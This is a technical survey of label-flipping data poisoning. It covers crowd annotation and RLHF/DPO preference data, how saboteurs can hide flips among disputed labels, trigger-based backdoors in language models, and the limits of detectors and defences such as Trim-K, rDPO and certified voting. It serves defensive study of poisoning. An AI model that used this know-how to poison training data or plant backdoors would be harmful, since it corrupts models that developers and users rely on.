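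### A saboteur with a rule

Both methods protect dissenters whose answers follow a pattern, but a saboteur's answers can follow one too. Suppose someone labels every comment that insults a particular ethnic group as inoffensive and labels everything else honestly. If such comments are common, the language model may infer the rule from the ten examples and so predict this person's labels well. If they make up only 2% of the data, the model may miss the rule, but its score will hardly fall. In either case, the score gives no grounds for ARTICLE to remove this person.

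NUTMEG would lower the saboteur's competence score if enough honest members of the same group labelled the same comments, but in a small group there may not be any. If each item has five labels and 20% of annotators belong to a minority, a saboteur who claims to belong to it will be its only representative on about 41% of the items they label (0.8⁴, the chance that none of the other four labels comes from the minority). If several saboteurs join the same group, they can outvote its real members on many of the other items. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by their behaviour when a dataset has no demographic information. That would make it even easier for saboteurs to avoid a low score, since people who follow the same rule would be given a group of their own.

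Consistency and group support therefore can't show that a view is sincere, but asking new people can help to test it. If the disputed labels reflect what most members of a real community think, other members recruited independently should often agree with them. Suppose 80% of members would share a sincere view, and only 5% would share one the saboteurs invented. The analyst could ask ten new members about one of the disputed comments and accept the view as sincere if at least four agree. This test would reject a sincere view about once in 1,000 cases and accept an invented one about as often, provided that the saboteurs have no influence over who is recruited.

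## What does an attacker lose by flipping only disputed labels?

Saboteurs can evade most of the tests described so far by flipping labels only where honest annotators already disagree. If they enter exactly the labels that some honest group would have entered, no analysis of the labels can expose them. But flips that look like honest disagreement tend to change the trained model less.

### Two truths, one dataset

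The earlier figure of one corrupted example in eleven comes from a proof by Kearns and Li, which Diochnos presents. At that level of corruption, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 10%.

Suppose there are only two items, u and v. In honest data, 90% of examples are u and 10% are v. The correct labels follow one of two rules. Both label u "yes", but rule 1 labels v "yes" and rule 2 labels it "no". A learner that gets v wrong has an error rate of 10%, so to do better it must find the right label for v.

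As each example is produced, the adversary has a probability η of being allowed to replace it with anything. The adversary always substitutes v with the wrong label, and the learner sees this mixture:

| Example | Share of the data | Share when η = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| u, labelled "yes" | (1 − η) × 0.9 | 81.8% |
| v, with the right label | (1 − η) × 0.1 | 9.1% |
| v, with the wrong label | η | 9.1% |

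When η is 1/11, v appears equally often with each label whichever rule is true, so the two rules produce identical data. A learner that chooses rule 1 with 95% probability when rule 1 is true will choose it just as often when rule 2 is true. Collecting more examples doesn't help. For a general error target ε, the critical rate is ε/(1 + ε). Higher rates are no better for the learner, because the adversary can leave the extra examples unaltered.

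This adversary changes items as well as labels, so v makes up 18% of the data instead of 10%. Someone who knew how common v should be would notice the tampering, although they still couldn't tell which label was right. An attacker who can only change labels doesn't change the mix of items.

### The same argument with labels alone

A label-only attacker who can choose which labels to flip can create the same confusion by flipping half of the labels on v. Each label then appears equally often on v under both rules, and the flip rate is only 5%. If chance decided which labels the attacker could reach, each label would need a 50% chance of being reachable for the attack to have this effect.

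*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) defines malicious and nasty noise so that they differ only in this respect. The number of corrupted examples follows the same distribution in both.

If 40% of honest labels on v already deviate, an attacker can produce an even split by flipping another 10% of v's labels, which is 1% of the dataset.

A similar argument applies to identifying saboteurs. Imagine two labelling projects. In one, 10% of annotators sincerely hold a minority view, and nobody is attacking. In the other, nobody holds that view, but 10% of annotators are saboteurs who enter exactly the labels that the sincere minority would have entered. Since the two projects produce the same labels, any detector that uses only labels must treat them alike:

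chance of accusing the saboteurs = chance of accusing the honest minority

A detector that catches these saboteurs 90% of the time would also accuse the honest minority 90% of the time.

Imperfect imitation gives the detector a limited advantage. Let d be the total variation distance between the two projects, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Then

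detection rate ≤ false accusation rate + d

If d is 0.2, a detector that flags the honest minority 5% of the time can catch the saboteurs at most 25% of the time.

Doing better requires evidence that the attackers don't control, such as the answers of newly recruited group members or, in the work of Steinhardt and colleagues, the manager's own ratings. In their procedure, the manager rates items only after everyone else has answered, so the attackers can't adapt to those ratings.

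### How well do disputed items hide flips?

Most attackers won't imitate an honest group perfectly, but many flips can still go unnoticed among hard items. In the two-group dataset used earlier, honest annotators deviate on 2% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, and hard items make up a fifth of the data. An attacker who flips 1% of all labels, all on hard items, changes 5% of the labels there.

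| Flips, as 1% of all labels | Change in the deviation rate | Labels needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, spread evenly | 2% to 2.96% on easy items | 2,700 |
| Blind, on hard items only | 40% to 41% on hard items | 103,000 |
| Directed, on hard items only | 40% to 45% on hard items | 4,200 |

The last column uses the sample-size formula from earlier and counts the whole dataset, although the evidence comes from only one group. When the blind flips are moved to hard items, detecting them takes a dataset almost 40 times as large, because nearly as many of them remove a deviation as add one. Directed flips remain fairly easy to detect.

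However, both figures for hard items assume that the analyst knows the 40% baseline from elsewhere. If the honest rate could be 41%, the analyst can't detect the blind attack with any amount of data, and if it could be 45%, the analyst can't detect the directed attack either.

A trusted sample of hard items solves this problem, but it requires many labels. If the analyst compares equal numbers of trusted and suspect labels on these items, detecting the directed attack takes about 1,700 of each, and detecting the blind attack takes about 41,000.

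### What can hidden flips change?

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) describes a general tradeoff for attackers. Bad data that resembles the good data can bias the result only a little, while data that would bias it more looks different enough for an algorithm to separate out. The paper therefore studies learners that return a short list of possible answers instead of one, and someone with outside knowledge chooses among them.

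The share of labels a saboteur can flip without standing out depends on how much honest annotators vary. Suppose again that honest annotators' deviation rates average 25%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A saboteur staying within two standard deviations of the average can make directed flips on about 10% of their labels. If 5% of the workforce does this, the flip rate for the whole dataset is 0.5%. Reaching a 5% flip rate would require half of the workforce.

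The effect on the model also depends on the kind of flip. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) is mainly about when the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels. With two classes, it always is if the flip rate is the same for both labels and below one half.

The blind attack on hard items meets this condition. It turns a 60–40 split into 59–41, so a learner with enough data still picks the same answer. The attack mostly slows learning. If the number of labels needed grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², the learner needs about 23% more labels on hard items. An attacker who chooses the flips that are hardest to detect therefore does very little damage.

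Random label flips harm some learning methods more than others. Cannings and colleagues simulated data with one class nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. Nearest neighbours and support vector machines were fairly robust, especially with a lot of data. Linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that each class follows a bell curve, remained clearly worse than the best possible classifier however much data it had.

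Directed flips can change the best answer. Let r be the share of agreeing labels that the attacker flips. The condition for the best classifier to stay the same then becomes

r < (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e))

The limit is about 17% on a hard item with e = 40% and 49% on an easy item with e = 2%, so disputed items take the fewest flips to change the learned label. If the learner gives each group of similar items its majority label, 1,000 directed flips can change the learned label of almost 10,000 hard items but only about 2,080 easy ones.

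Changing the model's answer on a hard item does less harm than changing it on an easy one. On the hard item, the model switches from an answer that 60% of honest annotators would choose to one that 40% would choose. On the easy item, it switches from an answer that 98% would choose to one that 2% would choose.

These two effects cancel exactly. Tipping n items takes about n(½ − e) flips and reduces the number of honest annotators' labels that the model matches by n(1 − 2e), so the model loses two matches per flip, whatever the value of e.

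An attacker who flips only hard items can do only limited damage. In a dataset of 100,000 items, changing the best answer on all 20,000 hard items takes about 2,000 flips and lowers the model's agreement with honest annotators from 90.4% to 86.4%. More flips on those items would not change the best answers again. To do more damage, the attacker has to flip easy items, where a deviating label multiplies the odds of a flip by 49, compared with 1.5 on hard items.

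This ceiling may help explain the results in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022). They trained small neural networks on artificial data with overlapping classes and compared several patterns of flips at the same overall rate. Flips on items far from the class boundaries did the most damage, significantly reducing accuracy even when only 10% of labels were wrong. By contrast, their theory predicts that with ten classes and flips spread uniformly, the best classifier can tolerate up to 90% wrong labels.

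*BadLabel* (2023) illustrates the same difference with a toy problem. Wrong labels near a boundary may shift it without ruining what the model learns, while clusters of wrong labels far from a boundary can teach the model a complicated and false rule.

Copying real human mistakes can also harm a model. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) note in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* that the human errors in CIFAR-10N reduce a model's accuracy by up to 6% more than artificial errors that confuse the same classes at the same rates. To investigate, they trained 1,500 networks, leaving out a different random part of the labels under study each time. The networks often predicted an annotator's wrong label for an image they had not trained on, but did this less often with artificial errors. Many of these images were in clusters of similar pictures, such as deer that people had labelled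 "horse", so the networks could learn the mistake from the rest of the cluster.

Lim and colleagues then simulated clustered errors in 35% of CIFAR-10's labels. Every training method they tested was 4.5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than when the same number of errors were near a network's decision boundary. An attacker who adds to an existing cluster of honest mistakes might therefore do real damage while looking honest. But about 17% of the labels in the study's human data were wrong, and Lim and colleagues did not test whether adding another 1% would matter.

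### How much room does an attacker have?

Attackers who can edit items can also hide by using "clean-label" attacks, in which a person would judge the label of every poisoned item to be correct (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*). Someone who can change only labels can't do this on a clear item, where the changed label would be plainly wrong, but a changed label on a disputed item can still pass as correct.

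Dey and Islam's overlap counts for CIFAR-10 also show how many inconspicuous flips are available. For example, if at least half of a dog image's neighbours are cats, relabelling it "cat" would not look odd. Counting such images takes only the frozen features and the correct labels, so Dey and Islam could do it for all 90 ordered pairs of classes before running any attack.

The count was zero for 29 pairs. One of these, truck to deer, was the only tested pair on which deleting suspicious labels removed the backdoor. The other three tested pairs had counts from 72 to 265, and about a quarter of the attack remained after the deletion.

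Another of their experiments tested how much concealment weakens the attack. They allowed the attacker to use only flips below a chosen level of disagreement with the neighbours. For truck to deer, even a loose limit of 90% disagreement reduced the attack's success from 99.9% to 1.7%. For dog to cat, success declined gradually as the limit tightened. A backdoor between dissimilar classes therefore seems to need conspicuous flips, whereas one between similar classes can use less conspicuous flips and lose only some of its strength.

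Dey and Islam trained models for only one of the 29 pairs with a count of zero, so the contrast between zero and non-zero counts depends on that pair. The other three pairs they trained models for were among the four with the highest counts, which leaves no evidence about pairs with just a few inconspicuous images. The counts also underestimate how many labels an attacker could flip inconspicuously, because several flips in the same region make each other look normal.

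The audit that performed best against an unaware attacker performed worst against one who knew about it. Switching to an audit the attacker hadn't expected did not reliably help. In one comparison, it raised the share of flips caught from 28% to 45%, but the retrained models were about equally vulnerable.

Hiding from an audit weakened the attack. On dog to cat, the informed attacks succeeded between 14% and 24% of the time after the defender deleted the most suspicious 5% of the data. Deletion lowered their success rate by only four or five percentage points, so even without it they would have succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 95% for the original attack. However, Dey and Islam limited their informed attacker, and regard the results as a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

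### Which goals need conspicuous flips?

An attacker with a narrow goal may need to flip very few labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 labels, or 0.5% of the training data, made a vehicle classifier identify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

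Those flips are much easier to see in the truck labels alone. The training set must have contained about 9,600 examples, of which roughly 290 were trucks. If all 48 flips were on trucks, the attacker changed about one truck label in six. With an honest deviation rate of 2%, the flips would be an excess of about 20 standard deviations. Even at 25%, roughly the rate at which CIFAR-10N's workers confused trucks with automobiles, the excess would be more than six standard deviations, provided that the analyst knew the honest rate for trucks.

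| Attacker's goal | Must the flips be conspicuous? | Best place to look |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model much worse overall | Yes, because the damage available on disputed items is limited | Deviations on easy items |
| Make it fail on one clear, rare class | Not in the dataset as a whole, but usually within that class | Deviations counted class by class |
| Plant a backdoor between dissimilar classes | Apparently yes, on evidence from one pair | Labels that don't fit the item's content |
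| Plant a backdoor between similar classes | Only partly, and hiding weakens the attack | Content, with some flips likely to escape |
| Tilt the model's answers to disputed questions | No | A trusted baseline for disputed items |

An attacker who hides by flipping only disputed labels loses least when the goal is to shift a model's answers on disputed examples. Suppose a company wants a moderation filter to be more tolerant of borderline comments, which 60% of honest annotators call toxic and 40% call harmless. In the two-group dataset, flipping 1% of all labels from toxic to harmless would lower the share of toxic labels on these comments from 60% to 55%, and flipping 2% would lower it to 50%. A filter that reports probabilities would become more lenient even before the majority changed. Many honest annotators would have given the same labels as the attacker, so comparison with a trusted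 baseline could reveal the shift but could not identify which labels were flipped.

How much effect an attacker loses by making an attack harder to detect remains mostly unmeasured. *AntiFLipper* (2025) proposes a defence for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data. It acknowledges that adaptive or colluding attackers may accept a weaker attack to avoid detection, but gives no numerical limit on this trade-off.

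The limit on damage and the equal harm per flip calculated above also assume a learner that follows the majority label in each group of items. A neural network might extend a bias learned from disputed items to similar but clearer ones, which would make hidden flips more harmful than calculated. Testing this would require adding directed flips to data with real human disagreements and measuring the trained model's answers on both disputed and clear items.

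## Why are preference labels for language models a hard case?

A preference label records which of two chatbot replies an annotator chose, and flipping it marks the other reply as the winner. Honest annotators often disagree about which reply is better, so in much of the data a deliberately flipped label can pass for honest disagreement.

### How choices train a model

The standard model of these choices, Bradley–Terry, dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score r, called its reward. The probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is

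P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, annotators prefer A 73% of the time, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score r, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then adjust the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. No human checks most of these replies, so a reward model trained on flipped labels can pass its bias on to the language model.

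Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model. In place of r it uses

β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to the prompt, and π₀(y) is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. The constant β controls how far the model can move from that copy. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made reply A 1,000 times as probable as it was and left B unchanged. The difference in reward is then 0.1 × log(1,000), or about 0.69, and the model predicts that annotators prefer A two times in three. Training adjusts the language model until such predictions fit the recorded choices.

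### Closer replies, more honest deviations

Let the reference label for a pair be the reply with the higher reward, and let d be the size of the gap. The honest deviation rate is then

e = 1 / (1 + exp(d))

As shown earlier, a deviating label multiplies the odds of a flip by (1 − e)/e. Under Bradley–Terry that is simply exp(d), so the evidence against a label depends only on the reward gap:

| Reward gap | Honest deviation rate | How much a deviation multiplies the odds of a flip | Chance that it is a flip, if 1% of labels are blind flips |
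|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 27% | 2.7 | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 7.4 | 7% |
| 3 | 5% | 20 | 17% |
| 4 | 2% | 55 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 148 | 60% |

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that this limit applies even to an analyst who knows the true reward gap, d. If a label is as likely to have been flipped as not, the best possible test on that one label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)), the same rate at which honest annotators pick the worse reply. They also show that a gap slightly larger than log n on every pair is enough to identify every flip among n pairs. For 20,000 pairs, log n is about 9.9, and with a gap that large honest annotators would pick the worse reply about once in 20,000 choices. No real preference dataset has such a large gap on every pair.

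Bradley–Terry also treats all disagreement as chance. If 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter reply and 40% always prefer the longer one, the formula fits a gap of about 0.4, the same as if every annotator chose the shorter reply 60% of the time. An analyst therefore can't tell from a small gap whether the disagreement comes from indecision or from a consistent minority.

### Why a single choice says so little

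Even before any attack, annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, as described earlier, and such disagreement shows up in reward models' errors. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, before adding any poison. It predicted the recorded choice on only 71.8% of held-out pairs. Some of the misses must be the model's mistakes, but an analyst who flagged every label the model contradicted would flag 28% of an unattacked dataset. If 0.3% of labels were blind flips spread evenly over the data, only about one in 130 flagged labels would be a flip.

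Most public preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the analyst also has to rely on a model's rating of the two replies. That model has usually been trained on the suspect labels.

Many prompts have no correct answer to check a label against. A trusted expert can settle whether a photograph shows a truck, but not whether advice about a necklace should take 53 words or 356. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, conclude that even manual screening can't reliably identify poisoned labels, because a suspicious label may just express an unusual preference.

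### How little data an attack needs

Later work still quotes budgets from studies in 2023 and 2024 that differ in what the attacker may change. Wu and colleagues only flipped labels. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) tested flips alone and flips combined with a trigger phrase at the end of the prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues inserted new pairs with replies that a language model wrote for the attack.

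| Study | Change to the data | Share of data | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Flips | 0.3% | The reward model favoured or disfavoured a chosen target nearly every time | Tried, with no significant effect |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Flips and a trigger | 0.5% | More harmful replies to prompts with the trigger | Tried at 5%, mostly failed |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Flips | 25% | More harmful replies in general | Not tried |
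| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Inserted pairs | 1% to 4.6% | Replies mentioned a chosen company or group in a chosen tone, in 18 of 24 cases | Not tried |

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that an earlier trigger attack, from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) by Rando and Tramèr, poisoned 3% to 4% of the preference data.

The 0.3% and 25% figures both come from attacks that only flip labels, but the attacks have very different goals. Changing how a reward model scores one target takes few labels. Making a chatbot harmful on every topic takes many more, because the flipped labels contradict most of the other data. A trigger makes this easier because the flipped pairs then conflict with the honest ones only when the trigger appears.

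Someone who can only change labels can't add a trigger phrase to prompts, but may be able to use one that ordinary prompts already contain. In 2023, *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* described an attack that used "How" at the start of a question as the trigger and flipped labels to favour longer replies. The poisoned model gave longer answers than a clean model to 70% of such questions, compared with 54% of other prompts. Longer answers are a mild harm, but the experiment shows that an attacker who can only change labels can tie a change in behaviour to particular prompts.

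The 0.5% figure amounts to about 212 pairs, but the attacker chose those on which a model trained on clean data most strongly favoured the recorded winner. Few hired annotators would have such a model. After the poisoned model had trained for five passes over the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its replies at 3.42 on a scale of 1 to 5. Choosing the same number of pairs at random gave 2.26, while choosing 4% of pairs by the clean model's preference gave 4.24. The best pairs to flip also varied between models, so an attacker who used the wrong model to choose them would lose much of the advantage.

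Even so, these budgets are tiny compared with the rate of honest disagreement. If honest annotators deviate on 25% of pairs, blind flips on 0.3% of labels raise the deviation rate to 25.15%. Detecting that change would take about 715,000 labels by the noise-floor formula given earlier, even for an analyst who knew the honest rate exactly. The safety dataset that Wu and colleagues used has about 330,000 pairs.

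Only 70 annotators produced that dataset. If they all did equal amounts of work, four of them could poison nearly 6% of it, and one could poison 0.3% by flipping about a fifth of their own labels. In the earlier example where honest annotators' rates varied, the test reliably caught blind flippers only if they flipped more than about 43% of their labels.

The attacks have since become better understood, though not easier to stop. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested 22 models and found that larger ones were not always more resistant. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) worked out the theory for inserted pairs and left flips to future work. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analysed the minimum number of flips needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. Given the flips from an existing attack, its method can search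 for a smaller set that produces the same reward model, so attackers may need fewer flips than earlier attacks used.

### What detectors have found

Wu and colleagues tried several defences against their language-model attack, and none had a significant effect. One defence trains a reward model, deletes the pairs with the highest loss, and trains again. It deleted 1.5 times as many pairs as had been flipped, or 0.45% of the data. Honest deviations are far more common than that, so they could easily account for all the deletions, although the study does not report how many of the deleted pairs were flipped. In a separate test on product recommendations with 10% of labels flipped, a method called ALIBI, which adds random noise to the labels, did better, reducing the attack's success from 100% to about 60% when the attacker was promoting a product and 40% when demoting one.

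Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 5% of their data and looked for the poisoned pairs in the trained model's internal features, gradients and losses. Features and gradients did not separate poisoned pairs from clean ones, and deleting the 10% of pairs with the highest loss left most of the poisoned pairs in the data. Deleting the 10% with the lowest loss removed about 60% of the most carefully chosen flips, probably because the model had learned to predict them from the trigger. Deleting low-loss pairs did not work well on flips chosen in other ways, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which end of the ranking to delete.

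Baumgärtner and colleagues call their inserted pairs difficult to detect because the planted replies closely resembled the originals and the reward model's accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72% after the attack. They didn't test a detector. The argument from resemblance is even stronger for flipped labels, because a flip leaves the text of both replies unchanged.

The most informative results for flips come from Luo and colleagues in October 2026. Their method, RW-DPO, uses the same formula as the flip model of Xu and colleagues described earlier, but it estimates the chance of a flip separately for each pair instead of predicting it from the pair's features. A penalty keeps each estimate at exactly zero unless the model clearly contradicts the label, and the method flags every pair with an estimate above zero.

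In a simulation with a simple model, the attacker flipped labels only on clear-cut pairs, those with a reward gap of at least 3.5. Honest annotators choose the lower-reward response in no more than 3% of such pairs. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the other pairs, and 91% of its flags were correct.

RW-DPO did much worse on a real language model. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. RW-DPO flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the unflipped pairs, and at best half of its flags were correct. If it flagged the same shares when only 0.3% of labels were flipped, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Some of the unflipped pairs may have had unusual labels from the start, so there may be a good reason for a few of the false alarms, but it would still be wrong to accuse anyone of flipping those labels.

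*SAFER* (2025) instead examines the reward model's internal activity, using a sparse autoencoder to break it into features people can interpret. These features can help developers choose which preference data to clean up, but they can also help an attacker choose which labels to poison.

### Training well without finding the flips

Luo and colleagues also measured the quality of the trained models. Another model compared their replies to 2,000 prompts with those from DPO trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means equally good:

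| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO and rDPO correct every pair for a known overall flip rate. PLC-DPO estimates whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied and mixes the corresponding losses.

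PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO without locating the flips. When 20% of pairs were flipped, about 20% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, the same share as if the correction had been spread at random, compared with 43% for RW-DPO. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, so part of their advantage doesn't come from correcting flips. A good win rate is therefore no evidence that a method can identify flipped labels.

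In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) reduce the influence of the pairs whose labels would change training the most if flipped, without trying to identify which pairs have been flipped.

Their analysis covers a simplified language model. A frozen network turns each prompt and reply into a list of features, ψ, and training adjusts one weight per feature. When the model gives the recorded winner a 70% chance, DPO pulls the weights towards that reply with a strength of 0.3. If an attacker flips the label, DPO pulls towards the other reply with a strength of 0.7, so the flip has changed the pull by 1. At 90% the strengths are 0.1 and 0.9, and the change is again 1. The effect of a flip on the pull therefore stays the same throughout training, and its size is

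s = β × ‖ψ(A) − ψ(B)‖

where the bars mean the length of the difference between the two lists of features. An attacker who can only change labels can't alter this score, because it is the same whichever reply won.

The first method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the defender wants to guard against. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight, and the highest-scoring pairs get the least.

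### What the guarantee is worth

Training follows the gradient, which is the average pull over all N pairs. Let t be the highest score left after trimming. Yang and colleagues prove that trimming and K flips together change the gradient by at most

B + K × t / (N − K)

B is the change that trimming causes on clean labels, and the second term is the most that K flips among the remaining pairs could add. The bound holds for any K flips, including ones chosen by an attacker who knows the defence. B is at most (K × t + S)/N, where S is the sum of the removed scores.

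Trimming isn't necessarily better than doing nothing. Without it, K flips can change the gradient by at most S/N, which is less than the upper limit on B. Suppose there are 160,000 pairs, K is 1,600, the removed scores average 1.5 and t is 1.2. The flips can then change the gradient by up to 0.015 without trimming. Trimming lowers this to 0.012 but may itself change the gradient by up to 0.027. It improves the worst case only if B is small, which requires the model to learn much the same things from the removed pairs as from the rest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't rank methods.

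If the weights stay near their starting values, the gradient bound also limits how far the finished model can drift. That limit can be loose, so Yang and colleagues also tested versions with regularisation, a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values.

Their main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, and flipped 30% of the labels. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The flips were random, concentrated on the highest-scoring pairs, or chosen by a targeted attack from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) that steers training away from the clean result. The table shows each model's distance from one trained on clean labels, measured by how differently the two spread their probability over 100 candidate replies, with zero meaning no difference.

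| Method | Random flips | Highest scores flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with regularisation | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with regularisation | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. In the targeted attack, only 42% of the flips were among those pairs, and Trim-K did worse than no defence unless it was combined with regularisation.

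Protection also does some harm when there is no attack. On clean data, Trim-K set to guard against 30% flips moved the model by 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K moved it by 0.007. Regularisation alone moved it by 0.069, which is more than ordinary DPO moved when 30% of the labels were flipped at random.

Trim-K with regularisation is harder to justify as a defence against smaller attacks. In tests on three datasets with 6,000 training pairs each, the targeted attack at a 5% flip rate moved ordinary DPO by 0.010 to 0.015. The model trained with the defence moved by 0.024 to 0.039, so the defence changed the model more than the attack did. At a 30% flip rate, the defence reduced the distance by 41% to 65%, but regularisation without trimming reduced it almost as much.

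None of these tests went down to the 0.3% that Wu and colleagues needed. The distance is also an average over many prompts, so a narrow attack on one topic might hardly affect it. The experiments used simple models trained on frozen features. A small neural network trained on the same kind of features gave similar results at 30%, but the proof doesn't extend to it because the effect of a flip changes while such a network trains.

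### Losses made for random noise

rDPO had the best result in the table and also the worst. If ℓ(A) is the DPO loss when A is the recorded winner, and ε is the flip rate, rDPO replaces that loss with

((1 − ε) × ℓ(A) − ε × ℓ(B)) / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 30%, each recorded choice has a weight of 1.75 and the opposite choice has a weight of −0.75. If A is the right label, it appears 70% of the time, so ℓ(A) has an average weight of 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1. The average weight of ℓ(B) is 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0. Random flips cancel out, which explains the distance of 0.010.

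The cancellation requires every label to have the same chance of being flipped. When an attacker picks which pairs to flip, nothing cancels the flips, and rDPO amplifies them by the same factor of 1.75. Under the targeted attack, the model trained with rDPO ended up almost four times as far from the clean model as the one trained with ordinary DPO. Both studies gave rDPO the true flip rate, which a real defender wouldn't know.

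WDPO, a method designed to handle differences between groups of people, had the smallest distance under the targeted attack. But its distance was already 0.096 with no attack, so its training differs from ordinary DPO regardless of the labels.

### Proving that K flips are not enough

Certified training aims to prove that no set of K label flips could change a particular answer. One method splits the pairs into groups without looking at their labels, trains a separate model on each group, and has the models vote. Each flip affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote. If one reply leads another by 100 votes, overturning the result takes at least 50 flips, no matter which labels the attacker flips.

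Certification is difficult here because it requires so many models. An attacker who flips 0.3% of 160,000 labels changes 480 of them, and certifying an answer against that many flips takes at least 961 models, even if they all agree. Each model would have about 166 pairs to learn from. Honest disagreement adds to the problem because models trained on so few noisy labels will often split their votes, and a narrow lead certifies an answer against only a few flips.

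The simplified DPO model allows a kind of certificate that takes less computation. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, by the same three researchers, also considers when K flips can't steer training to a chosen target. Training can settle on a model only where the pulls of all the pairs cancel out. K flips can change the total pull by at most the sum of the K highest scores. If the clean pulls at the attacker's target add up to more than that, K flips can't make training settle there. This proof rules out only one target at a time, so the defender has to guess which target the attacker has chosen.

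## How should labels be collected so that flips stand out?

Many of the tests described so far fail because they need data that developers can only gather during labelling. The way developers collect labels therefore determines which tests they can run later. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually that it requires extra labels.

### Overlap and random assignment

Suppose 5% of annotators collude and always enter the label that deviates from the reference. With one label per item, they control 5% of the labels. With three labels per item from randomly chosen annotators, and a majority vote, they control an item outright only if they supply at least two of its three labels. The chance of that is

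3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

This protection weakens as honest disagreement rises, because one colluder and one honest deviation also make a majority. The table shows how much the attack raises the share of items whose final label deviates:

| Honest deviation rate | One label per item | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 2% | 4.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 4.0 points | 4.1 points |
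| 40% | 3.0 points | 4.4 points |

Tripling the labelling bill therefore protects the final labels on clear items but not on disputed ones. On disputed items, overlap instead helps the analyst estimate the honest deviation rate.

The protection from majority voting depends on assigning items to annotators at random, which is easy to do. Colluders who can choose their items will put two accomplices on the same one. Their 15 labels per 100 items are then enough to control about 7% of the majority votes, and they can pick the items that matter most to them. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) also suggests shuffling the ID numbers of tasks and workers, since colluders could otherwise agree to give one answer on odd-numbered tasks and the other on even-numbered ones. Shuffling doesn't stop them from agreeing on a rule about content, such as always preferring the reply that praises a particular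 company.

The 0.7% also assumes that everyone does the same amount of work. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) warns that a few eager workers will complete enormous numbers of tasks if allowed, but that capping each worker's tasks may mean recruiting more people. *GENIE* (2021), which describes a system for human evaluation of machine-written text, reports that a small fraction of unreliable annotators could do up to half of the tasks. A cap on each account doesn't help if one person runs many accounts, a fraud that *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) calls a sybil attack, so the developer also has to check identities.

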